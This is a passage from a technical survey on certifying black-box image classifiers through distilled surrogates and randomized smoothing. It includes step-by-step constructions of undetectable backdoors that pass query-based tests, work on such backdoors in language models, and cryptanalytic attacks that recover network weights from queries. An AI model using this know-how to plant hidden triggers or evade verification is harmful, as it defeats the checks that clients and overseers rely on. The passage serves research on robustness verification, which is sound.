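| 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| 0.45 or more | 0.50 or less | none |

The bound assumes the worst case, in which every disagreement falls on a copy that A labels c. In the fourth row, A gives another label to only 5% of copies, so at most 5 of the 30 percentage points of disagreement can fall on those copies. T's true share of c is therefore between 0.65 and 0.75, which corresponds to a radius between 0.19 and 0.34. The radius in that row is small mostly because T handles noise badly, and only partly because the bound is loose.

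The same disagreement reduces the radius more when p is high, because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1. With σ = 0.5, a ζ of 0.01 lowers the radius by 0.01 at p = 0.60, about 0.05 at p = 0.95 and 0.40 at p = 0.999. Disagreement also caps the transferred radius at σΦ⁻¹(1 − ζ), even when the surrogate returns c on every copy. For this σ, the cap is 1.16 at ζ = 0.01 and 0.64 at ζ = 0.10.

*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a smoothing certificate as a lower bound over all classifiers with the same response to the noise at x. Measuring disagreement around x is therefore enough, even though the certificate also covers shifted images x + δ.

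For the same reason, the surrogate's weights affect this certificate only through the number p. Ettedgui and colleagues show that a certificate that ignores the shape of the decision boundary can greatly understate a smoothed classifier's robustness. In their CIFAR-10 test with uniform noise, nearly half of the correctly classified images showed signs of this. The surrogate's boundary can be inspected, but using its shape to enlarge the target's radius would require evidence that the target's boundary has the same shape.

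The full version of Theorem 2 also uses the runner-up's probability q:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q + ζ)).

The runner-up form can help when the simpler formula gives no certificate. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that it can certify an input whose top class has a probability below 1/2. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.55, q = 0.20 and ζ = 0.10, the simpler formula fails because p − ζ is 0.45, which is below 1/2, but the runner-up form gives a radius of 0.10. Ugare and colleagues' algorithm uses the simpler formula, which never gives a larger radius than the runner-up form.

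### Bounding the disagreement at one input

Nobody knows ζ exactly, but sampling can bound it. Ugare and colleagues' procedure, with the black-box target in the role of their modified network, works as follows:

1. Run the surrogate on many noisy copies of x, say 100,000, and compute a lower confidence bound on p. Store its labels and the random seeds that generated the noise.
2. Recreate the first 1,000 of these copies from their seeds and send them to the target.
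3. Count the copies on which the two labels differ, and compute an upper Clopper–Pearson bound on ζ from that count.
4. Subtract this bound from the bound on p. If the result exceeds 1/2, convert it into a radius.

Every step needs only hard labels. With an error probability of 0.001 and 1,000 copies, the bound is 0.0069 if there are no mismatches, 0.024 if there are 10 and 0.075 if there are 50.

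The radius is valid if both bounds hold. If the bound on p fails with probability at most α, and the bound on ζ fails with probability at most α_ζ, the probability that at least one fails is at most α + α_ζ. This is true even if the two estimates are dependent, so the procedure can reuse the same noisy copies for both. If α and α_ζ are both 0.001, the sum is 0.002, which means at most one invalid radius on average across 500 certified images.

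The trainer must test the surrogate on noisy copies that were not used to train it. A surrogate trained on the target's answers to the test copies may match those answers better than it would match the target's answers to new copies, and the bound on ζ would then be too low. If the trainer keeps adding queries until the bound looks good enough, they must also correct the bound for the repeated attempts.

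The trainer can tighten the result by counting only the copies on which A returns c and T does not, because no other disagreement lowers the target's share of c. The same derivation holds with the probability of such copies in place of ζ. The gain is largest for images near a decision boundary, where A often returns other labels.

### When the surrogate saves queries

The 1,000 answers used to bound ζ also show how often the target returns c, so they could certify the smoothed target directly. The table compares these two uses for σ = 0.5, with a total error probability of 0.002 in each case. It assumes that both models return c on the same share of copies and that the surrogate's share is estimated from 100,000 copies.

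| Share of copies labelled c | Direct radius | Transferred radius, no mismatches | Transferred radius, 10 mismatches | Most mismatches at which transfer is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 22 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 17 |
| 95% | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 7 |
| 99% | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.91 | 2 |

The surrogate helps because a rare event takes fewer samples to bound tightly than a common one. Ugare and colleagues calculate that it takes 216,900 samples to estimate a probability of 0.5 to within half a percentage point, but only 41,500 for a probability of 0.05. If the models nearly always agree, ζ is close to 0 and easy to estimate even when p is not close to 1.

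This advantage disappears when the target is very consistent. If both models return c on every copy, direct certification gives 1.25 and the transfer gives 1.23, because bounding how often the models disagree is then no easier than bounding how often the target returns another label. Ugare and colleagues therefore skip the transfer when the bound on p is above 0.99 for CIFAR-10 or 0.995 for ImageNet.

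With perfect agreement, 1,000 queries give a transferred radius that direct certification would need about 14,600 queries to match in the 60% row, 5,500 in the 95% row and 2,100 in the 99% row. But training the surrogate also uses queries. If training took 20 million queries, as it did for DUCD's CIFAR-10 surrogate, transfer would save about 4,500 queries per image in the 95% row and would have to certify roughly 4,400 such images to offset the training. With eight or more mismatches per thousand, transfer would never offset the training on such images.

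With enough queries, direct certification becomes the better method, because the sampling error shrinks in both methods but the transfer still subtracts the true disagreement. On CIFAR-10, Ugare and colleagues found that their method was no longer better once the modified network received about 75% as many noisy copies as the original had.

The reduction in queries is also small when a client needs only a modest radius. Suppose the client wants to certify a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.5, which requires the target to return c on at least 84.1% of copies. If A's lower bound is 0.948, ζ can be as large as 0.107. Showing that it is no larger takes 62 queries with no mismatches, 83 with one and 101 with two. Direct certification would take 93 queries if five of them returned another label. The surrogate can still guess c, which avoids the initial batch of queries that direct certification normally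 uses to make that guess.

Direct smoothing can also now be done with fewer than the 100,000 copies per image that Cohen and colleagues used. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, measured the average certified radius of Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.5. It was 0.276 with 100 copies, 0.430 with 1,000 and 0.501 with 10,000. They suggest using small samples for models behind an interface. A valid transferred radius cannot exceed the radius given by the target's exact probability, so even a perfect surrogate could recover only the part of the radius lost to sampling. Going from 1,000 copies to 10,000 increases the average radius by 0.071, or about 17%.

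Sampling in stages also saves queries. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, fix a radius in advance, draw 100 copies, and continue to 1,000, 10,000 or 120,000 only if the answer is still unclear. They divide the allowed error among the stages to keep the guarantee valid. For a noise-trained CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 0.25, the first 100 copies were enough in 75% of cases, and the average number of copies fell 20-fold. For an ensemble of ten networks, it fell up to 55-fold. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) stops sampling as soon as there is enough evidence, using confidence sequences, which remain valid however often the user checks them. The same methods could bound ζ, which would save queries on both sides of the comparison.

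Both methods can use the same answers, so a user could divide the allowed error between them, compute both bounds, and keep the larger. Using the surrogate would then do little harm when it disagreed with the target too often to help.

### Results on compressed networks

Ugare and colleagues tested their method on noise-trained networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 500 images in each experiment. In their main comparison at σ = 1, the average bound on ζ was 0.009 for the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network and 0.006 for the 8-bit ImageNet network. Pruning 10% of the weights gave 0.010 and 0.008. With 1,000 copies per image, the bound can't go much below 0.006, so the 8-bit ImageNet network's predictions probably almost never differed from the original's.

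Their largest speedup in the main experiments was 4.1 times, for the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network at σ = 1, where the time to reach a given average radius fell from 2.91 hours to 0.71. For the 8-bit ImageNet network, the speedup was 1.24 to 1.33 times. These times exclude certifying the original network. With a black-box target, the corresponding saving is in queries to the target, and the excluded computation is running the surrogate.

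The method worked better at larger σ, where networks keep their top label on fewer copies and p is further from 1. It worked less well as the networks diverged. For the ImageNet network at σ = 0.5, whose smoothed accuracy was 63.8% before any change, the results were:

| Change to the network | Average bound on ζ | Smoothed accuracy (%) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights | 0.006 | 63.4 | 1.19 |
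| 5% of weights pruned | 0.01 | 63.6 | 1.19 |
| 10% of weights pruned | 0.02 | 64.0 | 1.04 |
| 20% of weights pruned | 0.09 | 63.0 | 0.87 |

Pruning 20% of the weights lowered accuracy by less than a point, but it raised the bound on disagreement to 9% and made the method slower than certifying from scratch. Neither effect would have been apparent from the accuracy ratio, which was nearly 99%.

### Why a distilled surrogate may disagree more

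A quantized network inherits almost everything from the original, including most of its mistakes. A distilled surrogate may make different mistakes because it starts from different weights and often has a different architecture.

Research on independently trained networks gives a rough idea of how often this happens. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) describes a finding by Nakkiran and Bansal that two networks trained on separate datasets disagree almost exactly as often as each is wrong. The paper investigates whether this also holds for networks trained on the same data with different random seeds. In similar experiments in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), the test error of networks trained on the same data was typically 1 to 1.3 times their disagreement.

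Pape and colleagues' copies of CIFAR-10 classifiers fit this pattern, even though the copies learned from the targets' hard labels. A single copy of the most accurate target disagreed with that target about as often as the target misclassified images.

These figures are for clean images, and classifiers usually make more errors under noise. Horváth and colleagues trained networks with the same architecture and method but different random seeds, and measured how often the first two disagreed on noisy CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.25. The ResNet-110 networks disagreed on 14.2% of noisy copies and the ResNet-20 networks on 12.3%. The training method rewards giving the same answer to different noisy copies of an image, so networks with ordinary noise training might well disagree more.

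For an image with p = 0.95, a disagreement of 14.2% would reduce the radius at σ = 0.25 from 0.41 to 0.22. However, the 14.2% is an average over images, and the models must disagree less on images where both return the same class for nearly all noisy copies. If both return c on 99% of copies, for example, they can disagree on at most 2%.

Distillation should do better than independent training if the trainer queries the teacher with noisy copies of the images. Cohen and colleagues point out that the distributions of natural images and their noisy versions barely overlap once σ is moderately high, so clean queries give little information here. In *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer*, Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022) trained students to match a noise-robust teacher's probabilities on noisy CIFAR-10 images. Three students with different architectures from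 the teacher reached average certified radii of 0.554 to 0.564 at σ = 0.25, compared with the teacher's 0.550. Their training made 200 passes over the data with fresh noise each time, which would take 10 million queries to a black-box teacher.

Similar radii do not imply a small ζ. Vaishnavi and colleagues certified each student by sampling the student itself. A student and teacher could each return c on 95% of copies but fail on a different 5%, so they would disagree on 10%. At σ = 0.5, certifying each one separately would give a radius of 0.82, but transferring the student's certificate to the teacher would give only 0.52. The experiment still gives some reason to expect agreement, because the loss compared the two models on the kind of input that ζ concerns.

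If the target fails under noise, p − ζ falls below 1/2 for any surrogate, either because p is low or because ζ is high. The owner would have to put a denoiser in front of the target, and p and ζ must then both refer to denoised copies.

### A separate bound for each certified input

The ζ in the formula is specific to one image, so an average over images cannot replace it. Suppose someone certifies 500 images, each with p = 0.95 at σ = 0.5, using an average ζ of 0.01, and gives them all a radius of 0.78. The average would also be 0.01 if the models agreed on every noisy copy of 490 images and disagreed on half the noisy copies of the other ten. For those ten, the lower bound on the target's share of c is only 0.45. The smoothed target might give the unaltered image a label other than c, so the certificate could be wrong even at distance zero. Statements about a distribution of images require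 calibration, and they guarantee less about any one image.

Disagreements probably also concentrate on images near a decision boundary, where p is already low and subtracting ζ could leave no certificate. An attacker can look for such images, or for images unlike any the surrogate trained on. To certify a new image, a defender therefore has to send noisy copies of it to the target, however well the models agreed on earlier images.

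The bound also applies only to the version of the target that answered the queries. If the provider updates the model, the surrogate's p remains valid, but the defender must measure ζ again for every certified image. Ugare and colleagues designed their method for a similar situation. If the update is minor, the defender could use the old target's stored answers in place of the surrogate's, send the same noisy copies to the new version, and count the changed labels. There may be far fewer of these than disagreements with any distilled copy.

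## Carrying a certificate to the target itself

Users who receive the target's answers directly, without noise or voting, need the target claim to hold, meaning that T's label is constant throughout a ball around x. A certificate for the surrogate A supports this claim if the two models' scores are close enough everywhere in the ball.

### The margin condition

Let B be the ball of radius r around x. Suppose that at every point of B, each of the target's logits is within e of the surrogate's logit for the same class. Suppose also that A returns class c throughout B with a margin above 2e. At any point z in B, the target's logit for c is at least A_c(z) − e, and its logit for any rival class i is at most A_i(z) + e. Therefore

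T_c(z) − T_i(z) ≥ A_c(z) − A_i(z) − 2e > 0,

and T returns c at every point of B.

For example, suppose the surrogate's margin is at least 3 throughout a ball of radius 0.5. If each target logit stays within 1.2 of the surrogate's in that ball, the target's margin is at least 3 − 2.4 = 0.6, so its label is constant there. If the logits can differ by 1.5, the condition fails. Where the surrogate's logits are (3, 0), the target's could then be (1.5, 1.5), a tie.

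Deterministic verifiers can check the surrogate's side of the condition. The trainer only has to compare their lower bound on A's margin with 2e instead of zero. Randomized smoothing does not give a lower bound on A's margin.

Finding e is the hard part, because it has to hold at every point of the ball and not only at the queried ones.

### Why agreement is no easier to prove than robustness

Agreement on labels would be enough for the target claim, even if the logits were far apart. Suppose a certificate shows that A(z) = c for every z in B. Then T agrees with A throughout B exactly when T(z) = c for every z in B, which means that T is robust at x with label c. A proof of agreement throughout the ball is therefore a proof of the target's robustness, and any adversarial example in B that changes T's label from c is also a disagreement between T and A.

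So the surrogate's certificate does not reduce what remains to be proved about T. It helps only if agreement between the two models is easier to prove than T's robustness, which can happen when someone knows how the models are related. For example, a company that serves an 8-bit copy of a published network could bound the effect of the rounding layer by layer and calculate e from the weights. Someone with only query access to a distilled target cannot do this calculation.

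### A target that passes the tests

A company could build a target that behaves exactly like a robust classifier on every query but has an adversarial example next to every test image. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, show how to do this with a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets its owner change the output by slightly altering the input. Their simplest version computes a checksum from the signs of the input's values. The same idea works for CIFAR-10 images with 8-bit pixel values:

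1. The company trains an ordinary classifier N, divides an image's 3,072 pixel values into 64 groups of 48, and chooses a secret string of 64 random bits.
2. For each image, T adds up the pixel values in each group, as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and records 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even.
3. If the 64 results match the secret string, T swaps N's two highest logits. Otherwise it returns N's logits unchanged.

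Any given image matches with probability 2⁻⁶⁴, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. Until a query matches, each answer rules out only one of the 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible strings. DUCD's 20 million queries would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding a match, however the trainer chose them. If distillation then works perfectly, A equals N everywhere, and A and T agree on every queried image and, almost certainly, on all 10,000 test images.

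The company can still make any image match by changing at most one pixel value in each group by one step. This moves the image by at most √64/255 = 0.031 in the ℓ₂ norm. If A's label c has a certified radius of 0.5, A still returns c for the altered image, but T returns the runner-up. T therefore has an adversarial example within about a sixteenth of the certified radius.

Adding noise doesn't expose the backdoor either. If T rounds pixel values before adding them up, noisy copies match about as rarely as other images, so ζ is around 2⁻⁶⁴. The certificate for the smoothed target is then correct and almost as large as the surrogate's, even though T itself is not robust.

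The construction also limits certification without a surrogate. Suppose a certifier makes at most 20 million queries and wrongly certifies an image at most 0.1% of the time on any target. Suppose also that N is perfectly robust. Any certificate for T with a radius above 0.031 is still wrong, so the certifier issues one at most 0.1% of the time. Except with a probability of about one in a trillion, it gets the same answers from N as from T, so it must also fail to certify N beyond that radius at least 99.9% of the time. Smoothing avoids this problem by certifying a different classifier, and sampling can still support guarantees that allow a small share of exceptions.

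The problem would disappear with unlimited queries, because they would reveal the classifier exactly. For this reason, *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) treats black-box and white-box access as two ends of a spectrum. With 8-bit pixels the number of possible inputs is finite, but up to 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, images differ from a given image by at most one step in each of its 3,072 pixel values, which is too many to query.

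The example shows that a certifier who relies on queries must assume something about the target that rules out mechanisms like this checksum. It does not suggest that ordinary training produces one.

### Assuming a Lipschitz bound

One possible assumption is that the target's logits change at a limited rate. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance δ changes the output by at most Lδ. If each of the target's logits has constant L and its margin at x is m, the margin can fall by at most 2Lδ, so the label is constant within m/(2L) of x. With m = 8 and L = 10, a single query that returns logits certifies a radius of 0.4. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021) describes this use of the constant and a way to design networks whose constant is at most 1.

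For larger radii, the trainer can try to cover the ball with queried points. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) shows that if the network satisfies a Lipschitz condition, checking a finite grid approximates the distance to the nearest adversarial example with bounded error. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) gives a similar guarantee for grid search.

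A grid can also supply the e in the margin condition. Let L_T and L_A be Lipschitz constants for the target's and surrogate's logits. The difference between corresponding logits then has constant at most L_T + L_A. If the logits differ by at most e₀ at the queried points, and every point of the ball is within ρ of a queried point, they differ throughout the ball by at most

e = e₀ + (L_T + L_A)ρ.

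If e₀ = 0.2, both constants are 5 and ρ = 0.1, then e = 1.2, as in the example above, so a surrogate margin of 3 is enough.

However, the grid is far too large to query. Covering a ball of radius r in d dimensions takes at least (r/ρ)ᵈ balls of radius ρ, because their total volume must be at least that of the larger ball. For r = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1 in 3,072 dimensions, the minimum is 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷ points. Halving the spacing multiplies this minimum by 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵. Even a ball with a radius only 1% larger than a single point covers needs at least 1.01³⁰⁷² points, or about 19 trillion, so this approach is practical only when one query covers the whole ball.

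The surrogate is unnecessary here. In the example, the target's margin at each queried point is at least 3 − 2 × 0.2 = 2.6, and it can fall by at most 2 × 5 × 0.1 = 1 between that point and any other point it covers. The target's own answers and Lipschitz constant are therefore enough to prove that the label is constant. In general, if the surrogate's margin exceeds 2e₀ + 2(L_T + L_A)ρ, the target's margin at each queried point exceeds 2L_Tρ, which is enough to prove the same result without the surrogate.

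A surrogate would help if the *difference* between the models changed more slowly than the target does. Suppose the difference in each logit had a Lipschitz constant of 1. One query at x would then give e = 0.2 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.7 for the whole ball of radius 0.5, below the limit of 1.5. Direct certification from the same query would fail, because the target's margin of 2.6 could fall by as much as 5. Training on noisy copies may make the difference flatter, but measurements at a finite number of points do not bound its slope elsewhere.

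The target's own Lipschitz constant is just as hard to establish from queries alone. Wu and colleagues note that every network they studied with bounded inputs has such a constant, but that a tight one is difficult to estimate. Slopes measured between queried points give only a lower bound on the constant. *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (2020) points out that lower bounds and heuristic estimates do not give true robustness certificates. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid but loose upper bound, and requires the weights.

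A proven Lipschitz bound below 159 on each of T's logits would rule out the checksum target. If T's margin at x is 10 and its label changes within 0.031, at least one logit must have a Lipschitz constant above 159. A provider could publish such a bound, but a client without the weights would have to trust it.

### Assuming a known class of classifiers

A certifier might instead know that the target belongs to some class of classifiers H. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) study this case in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*. Their certifier also receives random inputs from the user's data and can query the target for labels. It must estimate the robust loss, which is the share of inputs that the target misclassifies or labels differently after some permitted change. For every data distribution and every classifier in H, the estimate must be within ε of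 the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of queries may depend only on ε and δ.

This is easier than certifying every image because it allows errors on a small share of them, but the answer still depends heavily on the class and on the shape of the permitted changes.

When a classifier splits a plane along a straight line and the permitted changes to an input x have ℓ₁ norm at most 1, the changed inputs form a diamond around x. A line that separates x from any point of the diamond also separates it from a corner, so querying x and the four corners shows whether x has an adversarial example. The total number of queries is of order 1/ε².

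With an ℓ₂ limit of 1, the diamond becomes a disc, and no finite set of points can replace the corners. However many points the certifier queries, a line can cut a thin sliver from the disc without separating any of them from x. Ashtiani and colleagues prove that deterministic certification is impossible here, and leave randomised certifiers to future work.

Certifying the disc becomes possible if the certifier's answer may lie anywhere between the robust loss at radius 1 and the robust loss at radius 1 + γ, plus or minus ε. The certifier can then query the corners of a regular polygon that fits between the two circles. Eight corners are enough for γ = 0.1, and 23 for γ = 0.01.

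This method scales badly. In 3,072 dimensions, a fixed set of corners would have to contain more than 10¹⁹⁰ points, even with γ = 1. For a linear classifier, a certifier can avoid this by choosing its queries adaptively. It uses binary search to find where the boundary crosses each axis, which amounts to recovering the weights.

Tolerance doesn't help with every simple class. Suppose each classifier in H gives label 1 to a single point p in the plane and 0 to every other point. H is simple by a standard measure, since its VC dimension is 1, meaning it can produce every labelling of one point but not of any two. Yet after any finite number of queries that all return 0, p could still be inside the smaller disc or outside the larger one. The checksum target causes the same difficulty with a more complicated set of exceptions.

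Ashtiani and colleagues explain the positive results with *witness sets*. A witness set for x is a set of points whose labels determine, for every classifier in H, whether x has an adversarial example. The diamond's corners, together with x, form such a set. More generally, a classifier in H may label some region of the ball differently from x. If every region that can arise this way contains at least one of a finite list of smallest regions, querying x and one suitable point from each smallest region is enough.

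They also show that an attacker who chooses all queries in advance and always finds an adversarial example when one exists must be using a witness set. So with non-adaptive queries, perfect attacks are possible only where certification is also possible.

A surrogate's certificate does not provide a witness set, because it describes only one classifier in H. If H contains A and every version of A with the label of one point changed, each point of the ball is a smallest region by itself, so the witness set has to contain the whole ball. Neural networks are flexible enough to make such exceptions, so knowing that the target is a neural network of a certain size is unlikely to help. The assumption about the target has to rule out the exceptions.

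### Backdoors that survive inspection

Anyone who reads the network's weights can see the checksum's secret string, and a large enough set of altered images would also reveal it. Goldwasser and colleagues fix this with a digital signature scheme, which has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can produce a valid signature on a new message, even given signatures on many others.

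The backdoored classifier treats one part of its input as a message and another part as a possible signature, which it checks with a built-in public key. If the signature is valid, the classifier returns an output that the message specifies. Otherwise it returns the original classifier's output. The company can sign any input with the secret key. Storing a 512-bit signature and one bit for the chosen output in the last bits of pixel values moves an image by at most √513/255 = 0.089.

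Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such a backdoor exists for every training procedure, provided that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, and they are enough to build signature schemes. The proof establishes two properties:

- *Black-box undetectability.* No polynomial-time algorithm with query access can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one, except with negligible advantage.
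- *Non-replicability.* Seeing backdoored examples doesn't help anyone without the key to produce new adversarial examples.

Someone with the weights might notice the signature checker, but still could not efficiently find an input on which the two classifiers differ. The backdoored and clean targets would almost certainly give the same answers to the queries used to train a surrogate, so a surrogate distilled from one would look just like a surrogate distilled from the other. Any certificate computed from the surrogate would be equally likely whichever target it came from, although only one of the targets may be robust.

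The checksum defeats a certifier who has only queries, even one with unlimited computing power, and it requires no cryptographic assumption. Signatures are needed to protect the backdoor from people who see its weights or its altered inputs.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove white-box undetectability for some simple networks, meaning that no efficient algorithm can detect the backdoor even with the weights and the training data. One construction uses random Fourier features, where a single hidden layer computes cosines with random Gaussian weights and training adjusts only the output layer. The malicious trainer follows the prescribed algorithm but draws the random weights from a distribution with a hidden direction. Adding a small vector along that direction to an input flips the sign of every hidden feature, which changes the classification. Distinguishing these weights from ordinary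 Gaussian ones is at least as hard as certain worst-case lattice problems, on which much of post-quantum cryptography relies. A similar construction for networks with one hidden ReLU layer relies on the assumed hardness of sparse principal component analysis, the problem of detecting a signal in only a few coordinates of noisy data.

A sound verification tool cannot certify a backdoored network that has an adversarial example next to every input. If the tool is efficient, it must also fail on nearly all honestly trained networks of the same kind, because otherwise anyone could use its successes to identify clean networks. Any valid certificate the tool does find is still a proof, so the result does not undermine a surrogate's deterministic certificate. It also gives no reason to extend that certificate to the target.

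Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a defence that smooths the classifier by averaging its outputs instead of counting labels. The smoothed classifier's accuracy depends on how smooth the true task is, and a provider who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger input changes. In the checksum example the changes are at most 0.031, so noise with σ = 0.25 would almost always disrupt them.

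### Later extensions and replies

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box undetectability to a wider class of networks and to language models. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that its code hides how it works. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa write in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that these constructions are far from practical, and that even the networks without backdoors used for comparison must contain obfuscated circuits.

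*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) adapts Goldwasser and colleagues' approach to convolutional and transformer image classifiers. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the trigger made the backdoored network classify ships as trucks 93% of the time, compared with 33% for a clean network. The backdoor reduced accuracy on clean images from 94% to 91%. On a dataset of blood-cell images, accuracy stayed at 98%.

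Goldwasser and colleagues did not examine whether someone without the key to their original random-features construction could find adversarial examples of the same strength. Bogdanov and colleagues criticise this omission and report that an efficient method can find stronger ones. Ordinary attacks might therefore already show that those networks are not robust, so the construction is weak evidence that a backdoor can hide in a network that otherwise appears robust. The criticism does not affect the signature construction.

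Their own backdoor is *statistically* undetectable, meaning the distributions of clean and backdoored networks are so close that even unlimited computing power gives only a small advantage in telling them apart. The network's first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The trainer chooses the matrix together with a secret vector z, so that x and x + z have almost the same output for any input x. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find such pairs.

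This is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, because a large change to the input has almost no effect on the output. It could cause harm by hiding a change that should matter, but it doesn't contradict a robustness certificate, which guarantees only that nearby inputs share a label. The result therefore strengthens the case that inspection can miss a backdoor, but it doesn't show that a statistically undetectable backdoor can break local robustness.

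*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker cannot install a cryptographic backdoor through the labels of poisoned training data alone. Any training procedure that can install a trigger rule from labelled examples is also a way to learn that rule, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run it to reconstruct the rule. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, the attacker's training cannot install it either. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, attack success and reconstruction rose together when the secret was easy to learn. Both stayed at chance when recovering the secret required solving a hard lattice problem.

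The cryptographic constructions instead rely on control over the weights or the randomness of training. Kaneko's result narrows the threat to people who have that control, including the company that trains a commercial target. It does not make certification by queries possible, because Kaneko's defender has the model's weights and labelled examples of triggered inputs, while a client who can only query the target may never see a triggered input.

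Goldwasser and colleagues also consider having the company prove that it ran the agreed training algorithm. Since their white-box backdoors alter only the random numbers used in training, the proof would have to cover those numbers too, or the client would have to supply them. Such a proof could rule out tampering, but it would not show that the honestly trained target is robust.

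## Recovering the target's weights exactly

Someone who works out the target's weights from its outputs has a surrogate that matches the target at every input, so a deterministic certificate for the surrogate also holds for the target. Cryptographers have developed attacks that recover the weights of some small networks. They treat the weights like the secret key of a cipher and choose queries whose outputs reveal them.

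### An affine function and a single ReLU

An affine function f(x) = w·x + b of d inputs has d weights and one bias, and d + 1 queries recover them all. The all-zero input returns b, and an input with 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere returns wᵢ + b. For example, if f(0, 0) = 1, f(1, 0) = 4 and f(0, 1) = −1, then b = 1 and w = (3, −2). If the label is the sign of f, the exact robust radius at x is |f(x)|/‖w‖₂, the Euclidean distance to the decision boundary. At (1, 1) the score is 2, so the radius is 2/√13 ≈ 0.55.

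A ReLU neuron computes z = w·x + b and outputs max(0, z). Suppose the target is

f(x) = 5 + 2·max(0, 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1).

This function is flat on one side of the line 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 = 0 and sloped on the other. An input on the line, where the slope changes, is called a critical point.

Jagielski and colleagues find critical points with a few queries. With x₂ fixed at 0 and x₁ running from −1 to 1, the output is 5 with slope 0 at x₁ = −1, and 13 with slope 6 at x₁ = 1. The lines with these slopes through the two points meet at x₁ = −1/3, where both equal 5. A query there returns 5 as predicted, so the slope probably changes only once in the interval. If the output differed, the search would continue on smaller intervals.

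At the critical point the gradient jumps from (0, 0) to (6, −4), which is the neuron's weights (3, −2) multiplied by its outgoing weight, 2. The jump gives the weights only up to scale, so we set the first weight to 1, which makes them (1, −2/3). The bias is then 1/3, because z is zero at (−1/3, 0). Losing the factor of 3 doesn't matter, because an outgoing weight of 6 gives the same function.

The change of slope at z = 0 is the same for max(0, z) and max(0, −z), so it doesn't determine the sign. The sign matters because the two functions are flat on opposite sides of z = 0. Here it is obvious which side is flat, but in a network with other active neurons neither side is, so the attacker needs another way to find the sign.

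### Networks with one hidden layer

Jagielski and colleagues attacked networks with one hidden layer and fewer hidden neurons than inputs. A random straight line through the input space crosses each neuron's critical surface once, so they can find a critical point for every neuron by searching along the line. At each critical point, they estimate the change of slope in every input direction by comparing outputs at nearby inputs.

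To find a neuron's sign, the attacker solves for an input at which every hidden neuron receives zero, and for a step that changes only this neuron's input. The step activates the neuron and changes the output in only one of its two directions. The second layer is an affine function of the first layer's outputs, which the attacker can compute once they know the whole first layer.

The number of queries the attack needs grows in proportion to the number of weights, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. The attack also needs logits in 64-bit floating point. On MNIST, it took about 150,000 queries to copy a network with 12,500 parameters, and the copy gave the target's label on 100% of test images. For a network with 100,000 parameters, it took about 1.2 million queries, and the copy matched the target's label on 99.98% of test images.

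About one gradient estimate in 10,000 was wrong, and each error also corrupted the affected neuron's bias, which made its output wrong on many inputs. One copy with 128 hidden neurons agreed with its target on only 80% of images. Jagielski and colleagues kept the recovered first-layer weights and used distillation to adjust the biases and the last layer, which raised agreement to 99.75%. With this repair, they copied a network with 400,000 parameters using 4.8 million queries and reached 99.31% agreement.

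### Working through a deeper network

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, extended the method to several hidden layers:

1. Search along random lines for critical points, which may belong to neurons in any layer.
2. Compute the weights at each point as if its neuron were in the first layer. Two critical points of the same first-layer neuron give the same weights up to scale, whereas deeper neurons give inconsistent results. Keep the weights that recur.
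3. Determine the sign of each neuron.
4. Use the recovered layer to calculate what the next layer receives, and repeat.

In deeper layers, about half the incoming values are zero at any given input, and the attacker can't recover the weights attached to those zeros, so they have to combine partial results from several critical points of the same neuron. Recovering each neuron's sign is harder still. If the layers get narrow enough, the attacker can choose inputs that produce almost any hidden values and test each neuron separately. Otherwise, they have to try all 2ⁿ combinations of signs for a layer of n neurons.

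Numerical errors also grow with depth. An error of 10⁻⁶ in the first layer's weights became 10⁻⁴ in the second, which could prevent recovery of the third. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov therefore refine each layer's weights by precisely locating more critical points before they recover the next layer.

### How close a recovered copy has to be

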